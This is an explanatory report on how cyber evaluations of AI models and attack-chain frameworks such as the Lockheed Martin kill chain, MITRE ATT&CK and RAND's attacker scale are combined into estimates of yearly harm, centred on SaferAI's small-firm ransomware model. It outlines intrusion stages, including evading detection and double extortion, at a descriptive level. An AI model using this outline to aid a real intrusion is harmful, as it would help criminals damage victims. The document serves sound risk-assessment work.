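# From Cyber Evaluation Scores to Estimates of Real-World Harm: How Attack-Chain Models Work and Where They Fail

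## What do cyber evaluations measure, and what is an attack chain?

Cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can do the work of a hacker. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run them, mainly to find out whether a new model would help criminals or hostile states break into computer systems. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of hacking exercises the model solved.

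An attack chain is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete to cause harm. The attacker chooses a target, gets in, gains control of more machines, and finally steals, locks or destroys something. Security specialists developed the standard descriptions of these chains to help defenders, well before language models could hack. Researchers now also use them to estimate how much damage an AI model might add. Because AI may help with some steps more than others, they judge how much the model helps at each step, then account for how many attackers there are, how often they try, and what a successful attack costs the victim.

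### What a score means

The same percentage on two tests can mean different things, because the tests can require the model to do very different tasks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the evaluations in use into a few types.

The simplest kind of cyber evaluation is a knowledge benchmark, an exam on security topics that is often multiple choice. A score of 80% means that the model answered four in five questions correctly. This is evidence of what the model can recall or recognise, but the test doesn't require it to attack anything. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) reviewed two dozen cyber benchmarks for the non-profit SaferAI to find some they could use to estimate harm. They rejected most of them, commonly because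 the questions were multiple choice, which they thought too unrealistic, or because a language model marked the answers.

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) come from competitions between human hackers. Each is a self-contained puzzle, such as a flawed program or a badly encrypted message, in which the solver must recover a hidden string of characters called the "flag". The score is the share of puzzles solved. This report refers most often to Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks. Much of the appeal of CTFs is that marking is unambiguous. But the model works in an isolated environment where the designer has provided a solution and no security team is watching, and neither is guaranteed on a real company's network.

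A CTF score also depends heavily on which puzzles are in the set. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 unpublished puzzles to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, and it solved 11, or 22%. It solved both trivial puzzles, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It would have scored 60% if the set had contained only the ten trivial and easy puzzles, and 12.5% if it had contained only the other 40.

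Some benchmarks use real flaws instead of invented puzzles. BountyBench, for instance, contains 40 vulnerabilities from "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security holes. The model has to detect, exploit or patch them in real code, and its score is the share of these flaws that it handles. The software is considerably more realistic, but exploiting a flaw in a test copy still leaves out the network around the program, the people who run it, and whatever the attacker wanted to do next.

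Cyber ranges reproduce more of a real target's surroundings. A range is a simulated network in which the model can attempt a multi-step attack from start to finish. The result is how far the model got, or how many of its attempts reached the end. An early mistake can block everything after it, as in a real intrusion. The opposition the model meets depends on what the designer built in, so completing the range doesn't necessarily mean getting past a working defence.

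Uplift studies test people, some of whom attempt a task with an AI model and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups in tasks completed or time taken. Strictly, it holds only for the participants, model and tasks in the study. Attack-chain models use "uplift" more broadly, to mean any change in risk when attackers use AI, compared with a baseline. The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers get no significant help from AI.

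Rodriguez and colleagues also list forecasting studies, which predict how a model would change the cost or frequency of attacks. These studies go beyond testing and belong with attempts to translate scores into real-world effects. That translation is difficult. A defender who learns that a model is very good at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) still does not know what to buy or change. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this difficulty to missing context, because the score comes without an explanation of how the skill would change the cost of an actual attack.

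### Capability, risk and harm

Capability, harm and risk are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions. Harm is damage that somebody suffers. Risk is how much harm to expect from a capability, given how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, benchmark designers identify a hazard when they choose a capability to test. Testing the capability provides only part of an estimate of how often the hazard will lead to an event, since practical constraints may keep attackers from using the capability much. The consequences also vary by capability. For example, a model might be excellent at breaking a kind of encryption that criminals never need to break, but a fraudster would get more use from its simpler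 ability to write a convincing email in good Norwegian.

Murray and colleagues express risk as expected economic damage per year, in US dollars, so that they can use one unit for everything. They acknowledge that cyberattacks also do psychological, reputational and physical harm, and can kill people when they hit targets such as power or water systems.

### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

The best-known description of an attack chain came out of the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it stands for the steps of finding and striking a target, and applied it to intrusions into computer networks. The intruders they had in mind were well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal economic or military secrets. Their version has seven stages, in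 a fixed order:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines a remote-control program with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in a deliverable package, for example a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, typically by email, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code starts to run, thanks to a software flaw or to something the user does.
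5. Installation: a backdoor goes onto the machine, so that the attacker can stay.
6. Command and control: the machine makes contact with the attacker's server, and a person now has remote control of it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, usually copying data out, sometimes altering or disabling systems, sometimes just using the machine to reach others.

Hutchins and colleagues wanted to persuade defenders that they were less outmatched than they thought. An intruder has to get through every stage, so one effective countermeasure at any stage stops the attempt. They illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In the first, the intruders use a "zero-day" exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw nobody has yet reported or fixed. The defenders can't counter the exploit itself, but they stop the attempt by blocking its delivery. A large improvement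 at one stage can therefore fail to help an attacker if the other stages stay the same, including when the improvement comes from an AI model.

This optimism depends on intruders returning to the same victim. These intruders did, and the defenders learned something about the intruders' tools from each failed attack. If a criminal gang moves on to a different small firm after every failure, the next firm has much less to learn from.

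### MITRE's catalogue of tactics

The seven stages are too coarse for most attacks, particularly the last, which covers nearly everything an attacker does once inside. Murray and colleagues therefore built their models on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. They preferred it because its larger set of categories fits both simple attacks of a few steps and long operations run by states.

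ATT&CK has two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is a goal the attacker has at some point in the attack, such as getting hold of passwords, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. The SaferAI models use the 14 tactics that the catalogue had in 2025. The table lists them with their aims, based on MITRE's short descriptions.

| Tactic | What the attacker is after |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning the attack |
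| Resource Development | Servers, accounts and tools to attack with |
| Initial Access | A way into the network |
| Execution | Getting malicious code to run |
| Persistence | Keeping the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher-level permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Escaping detection and getting round security tools |
| Credential Access | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Knowledge of the network and what is on it |
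| Lateral Movement | Reaching other machines |
| Collection | Gathering the data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicating with the machines under the attacker's control |
| Exfiltration | Getting the data out |
| Impact | Manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data |

There are now 15 tactics because the April 2026 release split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which means hiding among normal activity, and Defense Impairment, which means breaking the security tools themselves (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The current version dates from October 2026 and has 227 techniques under the 15 tactics, according to MITRE's release notes. The notes also list new techniques involving AI and a newly catalogued campaign in which intruders used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

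The editors had changed the list of tactics before. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020), which describes the catalogue's design, reports that the first public version had nine tactics, that Collection used to be part of Exfiltration, and that Impact was added only in 2019, when ransomware and other destructive attacks had become too common to leave out. The editors draw the boundaries between tactics according to what they judge useful to defenders, and attacks have no natural division into 14 or 15 parts.

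MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that ATT&CK's tactics have no order and that a single intrusion need not include all of them. ATT&CK is therefore not a longer kill chain, though people easily mistake it for one when they see the tactics laid out from left to right in a table. Murray and colleagues add that an attacker may return to the same tactic several times. They treat the left-to-right order as a rough guide to how an attack tends to go.

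ATT&CK also doesn't assign probabilities to its tactics or techniques. An entry means that somebody has done what it describes, or in some cases that security researchers have shown it can work and expect attackers to adopt it. It doesn't show how often attempts fail. The catalogue is also an incomplete record of what attackers do, because its main source is public reporting on suspected state-linked groups, and Strom and colleagues say that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. Modellers can therefore use ATT&CK to name the steps in an attack chain, but they have to get the probabilities from elsewhere.

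### RAND's scale of attackers

A step's difficulty depends on who attempts it. Murray and colleagues describe attackers using a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft. The scale has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, each defined by the people, time and money behind an operation. The table gives shortened versions of the definitions, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

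| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal hacking group |
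| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | A leading state-sponsored group |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists ahead of the public state of the art, years | Up to $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of a most capable state |

The levels rate operations, not the people who carry them out. A capable criminal group that sends out an untargeted attack is running an OC2 operation, even if its most capable operations are OC3. Murray and colleagues simplify this by using "OC3 actor" to mean one whose operations reach OC3 at most. OC3 also covers varied operations, since RAND includes those by disgruntled employees, who have little money but are already inside the target organization.

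### One ransomware attack, tactic by tactic

Murray and colleagues model nine scenarios. In one, an OC3 gang attacks a small business with ransomware, software that encrypts the victim's files so the gang can demand payment for the key. Such an attack might, in outline, go like this.

The gang looks for companies that run a vulnerable application on the open internet (Reconnaissance) and gathers the servers and malicious software it will need (Resource Development). It breaks into one such application (Initial Access), runs its own code there (Execution), makes sure it can come back later (Persistence) and sets up a channel for sending the machine commands (Command and Control). This first machine probably doesn't hold much of interest, so the gang looks for what else is on the network (Discovery), obtains administrator rights (Privilege Escalation) and passwords (Credential Access), and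 uses them to reach a second machine (Lateral Movement). It looks around again from there, may need other passwords, and moves on to a third. Throughout, it tries to keep the company's staff and security software from noticing (Defense Evasion). Once it has found the files that matter, it gathers them (Collection), copies them to its own servers (Exfiltration) and encrypts the originals (Impact). The gang then demands a ransom both for the decryption key and for a promise not to publish the copies, a practice known as double extortion.

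Everything from the gang's first look around the network onwards falls into stage seven of the kill chain. The gang used Discovery, Credential Access and Lateral Movement more than once. It might not have needed Privilege Escalation if it had already had administrator rights on the first machine. If it had failed to copy the files out, it could still have encrypted them and demanded a smaller ransom.

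The size of the loss depends in large part on the victim, including whether the company has good backups and whether it pays the ransom or refuses and stays closed for three weeks. ATT&CK's tactics and techniques describe only what the attacker does, so they don't include these factors.

### From a percentage to dollars a year

In 2025, as Murray and colleagues report, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 solved about 60% of the tasks in Cybench. That is some 24 puzzles out of 40. The statement policymakers would like to have is of another sort: that criminals' use of such a model adds so many dollars a year to the losses from ransomware. One is a proportion of a fixed set of exercises, and the other is an amount of money per year, compared with a world in which attackers had no such help. No arithmetic on the 60% alone will turn it into dollars, any more than a driving-test pass rate will turn into a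 number of road deaths. An attack-chain model has to supply these links in between:

- From score to step probability: how likely an attacker who uses a model with this score is to complete a given step, such as Initial Access, once the earlier steps have succeeded.
- From step probabilities to chain probability: how likely one attempt is to get through every step it needs.
- From chain probability to successful attacks per year: how many attackers there are, and how many attempts each of them makes.
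- From successful attacks to money: how much damage each one does.

Modellers do the calculation twice, once for attackers with the AI model and once for the baseline. The difference between the two totals is the extra loss.

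## How does an attack chain yield an estimate of yearly harm?

To estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack, modellers multiply four numbers:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chain probability × damage per successful attack

An "actor" can be a lone hacker or a gang. In their December 2025 cyber models, Murray and colleagues make this calculation separately for each kind of attack.

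Risk analysts in other fields usually work with three factors: how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI's companion paper on method (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), splits the first factor into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could affect them differently. It might draw in new criminals or let existing ones work faster. Because the four factors multiply, yearly harm would slightly more than double if AI raised each by 20%.

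Others have adopted this approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts SaferAI's method among the few that have become a foundation for the field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses nearly the same equation but combines actors and attempts into a single volume of attacks. It adds up the extra harm from each attack pathway. Its main version holds the damage per successful attack fixed, whereas SaferAI's method allows AI to affect all four factors.

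### From fault trees to attack chains

The approach comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They describe the ways an accident could unfold and estimate how likely each is. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forward to its possible consequences. Regulators can use these estimates to set a limit on the risk itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

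The equivalent in computer security is the attack tree. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) complained that "security" means little unless one says from whom and for how long, and wanted a way to model threats. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root, and the ways of reaching that goal are its branches. If the goal is to read a company's payroll file, one branch might be bribing an employee and another getting a manager's password, which would divide again into ways of getting it. A tree can be useful without numbers. *Attack Trees* (2014), a textbook chapter, suggests using one to find threats or organise known ones. But a patent that Schneier filed in 1996 already allowed each point in the tree to have a cost, a time or a probability, from which an analyst could calculate a value for the whole attack.

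SaferAI based its model on MITRE's tactics, which are general and limit an attack to 14 main steps. Murray and colleagues decided against drawing a tree for one typical company network and using it to represent all similar companies. Networks differ, so a single one would miss much of the variety in how AI might help attackers. There is also little data on particular network setups, and a detailed tree would need an impractical number of expert estimates, especially if the experts also had to say how each step's odds depended on the others.

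This makes each question harder for the experts. For example, an expert gives one probability for all the times an attack uses Lateral Movement. To do that properly, the expert has to guess how many times it will come up and consider that a method that has worked once will probably work again.

Modellers must judge how finely to divide an attack. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark. But they concede that dividing an attack commits modellers to particular routes, so the model will miss some that an expert would have considered when answering a broader question. Two experts may also picture different attacks when answering questions about the same steps, in which case their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

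Researchers can also skip the steps and ask experts to estimate the total yearly harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, did this for worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. When the experts assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available, their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Asking for the total takes far fewer questions, but when two experts give very different totals, researchers can't tell from the totals alone whether the experts disagree about the number of attackers, the success rate or the damage. In the comments under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post by SaferAI, a defender of the step-by-step method said that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently, and worried that asking for totals would rely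 still more on each expert's private view of the world.

### The nine scenarios

Each SaferAI model covers one scenario, which combines a level of attacker on RAND's scale, a type of target and a method of attack. The methodology paper reports 560 possible combinations. Murray and colleagues cut these to nine with advice from four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that were common in the past, and dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

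| | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Deceptive emails that redirect an invoice payment |
| 2 | OC2 | Data-rich organisations, such as clinics and law firms | Data theft using purchased passwords, then extortion |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Password theft by email, for sale to other criminals |
| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails, sometimes for ransom |
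| 5 | OC3 | Small firms (revenue $10m to $50m) | Ransomware with double extortion |
| 6 | OC3 | Large firms (revenue $250m to $1bn) | Ransomware with double extortion |
| 7 | OC4 | A regional electricity company | Sabotage that causes power cuts |
| 8 | OC4 | A major electricity company serving several states | Sabotage that causes power cuts |
| 9 | OC5 | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

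Scenarios 5 and 6 are the same attack on a smaller and a larger victim, and so are 7 and 8. The pairs are meant to explore whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger and better-defended targets.

The team also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The nine scenarios are therefore not a representative sample, and their average would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole. Adding up their losses wouldn't give the world's total either, because the team often narrowed a scenario to make its numbers more accurate.

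### Which tactics go into the chain

The modellers consider each of the 14 tactics and leave out any whose failure would not end the attack, even if it is common. In the small-firm ransomware scenario they leave out Persistence, although Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases, found some form of it in 82% of the attacks it observed in 2022. Gangs now work so quickly that they can often finish without securing a way back in. The security company Secureworks reported that the average time they spent inside a network fell from four and a half days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023. The modellers also leave out Credential Access, because they consider it helpful but not essential and because it overlaps with Privilege Escalation.

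Defense Evasion has no separate probability, although the authors consider it essential. An attacker has to avoid detection throughout the attack, so the risk of getting caught already lowers the odds of every other step. A separate probability would count that risk twice.

The model keeps Reconnaissance and Resource Development in the chain but sets the probability of success at 100% for both, because an attempt begins only when the gang tries to break into a vulnerable application it has already found. A gang that can't find a vulnerable company, or has no tools, never starts, so the model represents this as fewer attempts. Murray and colleagues expect AI to improve the quality of this preparation, but with both steps fixed at 100%, the model can only represent that improvement as better odds at later steps.

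In the model, each remaining step either succeeds or fails. A real intruder might copy only half the files, or get in but leave traces that make a later step harder.

Modellers sometimes break a tactic into techniques, mainly when AI is likely to help with some techniques more than others. They then combine the techniques according to one of three rules. Suppose one technique works 80% of the time and another 50%.

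- **AND:** the attacker needs both. The probabilities multiply, giving 40%.
- **OR:** either is enough, and the attacker can try both. The attacker fails only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so the tactic succeeds 90% of the time. This assumes that the two fail independently of each other.
- **CHOICE:** either is enough, but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because the first try would give the game away. The probability is 80% or 50%, depending on the choice. If half of attackers chose each, it would be 65% overall.

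The chain probability is the product of the step probabilities, each of which assumes that the attacker has reached that step. The probability for Lateral Movement, for instance, applies only to intruders who already have the higher permissions they need, and it would be lower for intruders in general. Each step's probability should depend on success at every earlier step, but Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded, to keep the questions simple. The two probabilities are the same if nobody can complete the previous step without completing the ones before it. Otherwise, the product can be wrong.

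### The ransomware baseline in full

SaferAI published a complete baseline for one scenario, number 5, which covers ransomware against small firms. The attackers are OC3 gangs of about ten people. They use ransomware from a larger criminal group, which takes roughly 20% of each ransom. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and generally get the basics of security right.

The table gives the authors' low, most likely and high values for each step. The authors think there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value. The last column applies the most likely values to 2,000 attempts.

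| Step | Low | Most likely | High | Attempts still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2,000 |
| Resource Development | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2,000 |
| Initial Access | 25% | 60% | 90% | 1,200 |
| Execution | 20% | 50% | 90% | 600 |
| Privilege Escalation | 25% | 70% | 90% | 420 |
| Discovery | 70% | 85% | 95% | 357 |
| Lateral Movement | 50% | 65% | 80% | 232 |
| Collection | 75% | 90% | 95% | 209 |
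| Command and Control | 80% | 90% | 100% | 188 |
| Exfiltration | 70% | 85% | 90% | 160 |
| Impact | 60% | 80% | 90% | 128 |

So 128 attempts in 2,000 succeed, or 6.4%:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

Even the least likely step works half the time, but only about one attempt in 16 gets through all of them. Multiplying the step probabilities also limits how much an improvement at any one step can add. The chain probability would rise by only 11% if Collection always succeeded, whereas it would double if Execution did.

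These step probabilities are mostly judgements, because hardly any statistics measure how often attackers succeed at a given step. The authors found no success rates for Initial Access. For Execution, they had a market overview in which about half of companies used advanced detection software, and they settled on 50% with a very wide range. For Lateral Movement, they knew, among other things, that about a third of British businesses keep a backup physically cut off from the internet, so an intruder can't reach it from another machine.

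An expert then reviewed the baseline. Murray and colleagues report in the methodology paper that the SaferAI team once tested whether such reviews catch mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasoning behind them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a deliberately false number may be easier to spot than an honest estimate of 60% that should be 45%. Murray and colleagues also worry that reviewers who see a finished model will stay too close to its numbers.

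For the rest of the formula, Murray and colleagues assume ten gangs, a number they reach by narrowing down a rough count of ransomware groups, and 200 attempts per gang per year, based mainly on how much work ten people can do. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8m. The yearly harm is therefore:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8m = about $102m

### What a successful attack costs

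The $0.8m consists of an expected ransom of $165,000 and a recovery cost of $650,000, which come to $815,000. (Without the rounding, the yearly total would be about $104m.)

The ransom figure starts from a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, in which the average payment by firms with $10m to $50m in revenue was $106,000. Murray and colleagues treat this as a median, but they need the mean, which is higher because a few victims pay far more than the rest. In an earlier Sophos survey, the mean ransom demand for firms of this size was about five times the median, so they multiply by the same ratio and get $550,000. About 30% of victims pay, according to Coveware and the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis. The expected ransom per successful attack is therefore 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

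This derivation is shaky. The ratio comes from what gangs demanded, but the authors apply it to what victims paid. The result also does not fit well with their description of the gang, which hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000. However, Coveware reported a mean payment of about $550,000 in early 2025, though for victims of all sizes. The 30% is uncertain too. In the Sophos survey, 56% of victims had paid and recovered their data, perhaps because the questions were about each firm's worst attack. Using 56% would nearly double the expected ransom. The authors' range for the expected ransom is $50,000 to $400,000.

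Recovery costs include lost business, staff time and replacement equipment. The $650,000 estimate is close to the $638,000 that firms with 100 to 250 employees reported to Sophos in 2025. The range is $0.3m to $1.5m, and its top matches what firms in this revenue bracket reported a year earlier. Recovery makes up four-fifths of the total damage, so most of the harm in this model is money that the gang never receives.

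That is why it matters where the model includes the 30% chance that a victim pays. The modellers put it in the damage figure, and count an attack as successful once the gang has stolen and encrypted the data. They could have made payment the last step of the chain, since MITRE lists extortion as a technique under Impact. The chain probability would then have fallen to 1.9%, and the model would have left out the recovery costs of the 70% of victims who refuse to pay.

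The estimate still leaves out partly successful attacks. If a gang encrypts a victim's files but fails to steal any, the victim has to recover, but the attempt counts as a failure in the chain. If the odds at the other steps stayed the same, there would be about 39 such attacks a year on top of the 128. At the full recovery cost, they would add about $25m a year.

### Checks against criminals' income

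Murray and colleagues compare the results with what ransomware criminals seem to earn. In the model, each gang completes about 13 attacks a year, receives a payment from about four of them, and takes in $2.1m. That is $210,000 per member, or perhaps $150,000 after the ransomware supplier's share and other costs. They estimate that a Russian cybersecurity professional earns about $30,000, so the crime would be financially worthwhile. But the modelled income is low compared with the $1.9m that one affiliate of LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, reportedly extorted over three years.

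The other comparison is with worldwide ransom payments. The ten gangs collect about $20m a year and have 100 members, out of perhaps 3,000 people who do this work worldwide. If all 3,000 collected as much per person, ransoms would total about $600m a year. Chainalysis put the total for 2024 at $813m.

The agreement is decent for such rough numbers, but both checks concern ransoms, which are only a fifth of the damage, and neither tests the recovery cost. The checks also test only the product of the factors, so 400 attempts per gang with a success rate of 3.2% would give the same income. They aren't fully independent of the model either, because one of the calculations behind the figure of 200 attempts already assumed a success rate of around 10%.

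### Ranges instead of single values

The $102m comes from multiplying single values, and the ranges in the table show how uncertain those values are. The chain probability would be 0.1% if every step had its low value and 43% if every step had its high value. Neither is a sensible limit, because it is very unlikely that all nine uncertain steps are at the same extreme.

Multiplying the most likely values is also misleading because the most likely value can differ from the average. For the number of gangs, the authors give a low value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a high value of 40. The range extends much further above 10 than below it, so the average is above 10.

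Murray and colleagues therefore turn each estimate into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value is. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as gangs, attempts and dollars they use a relative of it called the PERT distribution, defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its average is:

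(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

If 1 and 40 were the minimum and maximum, the average number of gangs would be 13.5. The fitted average should be higher, because the fitted distribution includes a 5% chance of more than 40 gangs.

Monte Carlo sampling combines the distributions. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly harm. It repeats this many times (100,000 in the published table of AI-assisted estimates), and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. When several experts have given estimates, the computer picks one at random for each draw and uses only that expert's values. An expert who expects AI to help a lot with one step may well expect it to help with others, and mixing different experts' answers within a draw would hide this and make the total look more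 certain than it is.

The modellers lay out the calculation as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor is a point and arrows show which factors depend on which. For the baseline, this mostly just organises the multiplication. It is more useful with AI, because the benchmark score becomes another point, with arrows to the steps and quantities it affects, so a higher score can change many of them at once. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also considered models that follow an attack through time, but these need numbers that researchers rarely have. Their network leaves out some likely connections. For example, it has no arrow from the chain probability to the number of actors, although they would expect more criminals to try an attack that works more often.

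The resulting range covers uncertainty about the average yearly loss but not how much losses vary from year to year, so the loss in a year with one enormous attack could fall far outside it. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates risks in which rare disasters account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling those separately.

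## How is a benchmark score turned into a step's chance of success?

In the ransomware baseline, a gang without AI has a 60% chance of getting through Initial Access. To estimate the chance with AI from a benchmark result, SaferAI's team shows an expert one benchmark task and asks them to suppose that it is the hardest one a hypothetical model can solve. The expert then estimates how likely an attacker with full access to that model would be to complete the step.

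Repeating the question with harder tasks gives a step probability for each level of capability. When a company releases a new model, anyone can find the hardest task it solves and look up the matching probabilities, without calling the experts back. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds more than nine times in ten. The hypothetical model in the question can also solve every easier task and usually fails at harder ones. Murray and colleagues encourage experts to consider what else such a model would be good at, because no attacker will meet that exact task inside a real company. An expert therefore has to guess the model's general ability from one task, then guess how much that ability would help a criminal.

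### The pilot study

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) tried this on a single step. In its scenario, a criminal group uses deceptive emails to get into a very large company and install malware. Experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. Without AI, the chance was 25%, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study.

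The tasks came from Cybench, which lists a first solve time for each puzzle: how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

| Cybench task | First solve time | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | Analyse a malicious script |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | Find a memory flaw in a program |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | Get round limits on what a program accepts as input |
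| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | Exploit the way a program loads stored data |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | Get past a firewall protecting a web application |

The experts met online for two hours, in two groups, and spent 15 minutes on each task. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with their group and then revised it. The discussion could change an estimate a great deal, as when one expert lowered theirs for the easiest task from 75% to 30%.

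The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of early 2025, and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest of the five tasks.

Very few people produced these numbers. Of the 20 experts invited, nine took part and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. From the third task on, the published answers come from five people.

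On the fourth task, three of those five were in one group and gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other group both gave 33%. The average, 48%, is not close to any of their answers. The first group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

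Both groups had accepted the same assumption about what the model could do, so better measurements of puzzle-solving would not have resolved their disagreement. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more CTFs won't help. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, and research into why experts disagree about what a test shows.

Participants also found the question unclear. They asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or had done so only once. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

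### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

For the December 2025 models, Murray and colleagues used the same approach on a whole scenario, the ransomware attack on a small firm. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of capability, 50 estimates in all, and then repeat the process in a second round.

The study followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others think and then revise. For each estimate, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. Between rounds, they discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The discussion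 was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts didn't have to agree, and the modellers combined their second-round answers mathematically.

To limit the work, the team didn't ask about steps with a baseline of 85% or more, because it judged that AI could add little there. In the ransomware scenario this removed Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. Together, though, about four in ten attempts that reach these four steps still fail at one of them (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.59). A model that made all four certain to succeed would raise the chain probability by about 70%, and the estimates leave out any such gain.

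For Initial Access, the experts thought a model that could solve only the easier tasks would hardly help the gang. Their estimates jumped once the model could solve tasks that involved exploiting flaws much like those the gang needs, then levelled off. Ten more points on the benchmark could therefore raise the estimate a lot or hardly at all, depending on which tasks the model had newly solved.

Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same value on one factor for all five tasks. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. Since the simulation picks one expert at random for each draw, each of the nine determines about 11%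 of the results.

Larger panels are possible. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 subject experts and 22 general forecasters on similar conditional questions about epidemics, but the participants didn't have to fill in a ten-factor model twice.

### Putting the tasks in order of difficulty

The method only works if the tasks have an order of difficulty that models roughly follow. Cybench's 40 puzzles cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and exploitation, and they can be ranked by first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. This ranking is imperfect because a puzzle may take a long time when it is tedious rather than difficult, and the fastest team may have happened to know the trick. Experts in the pilot suspected that Unbreakable was easier than its first solve time of two hours suggested.

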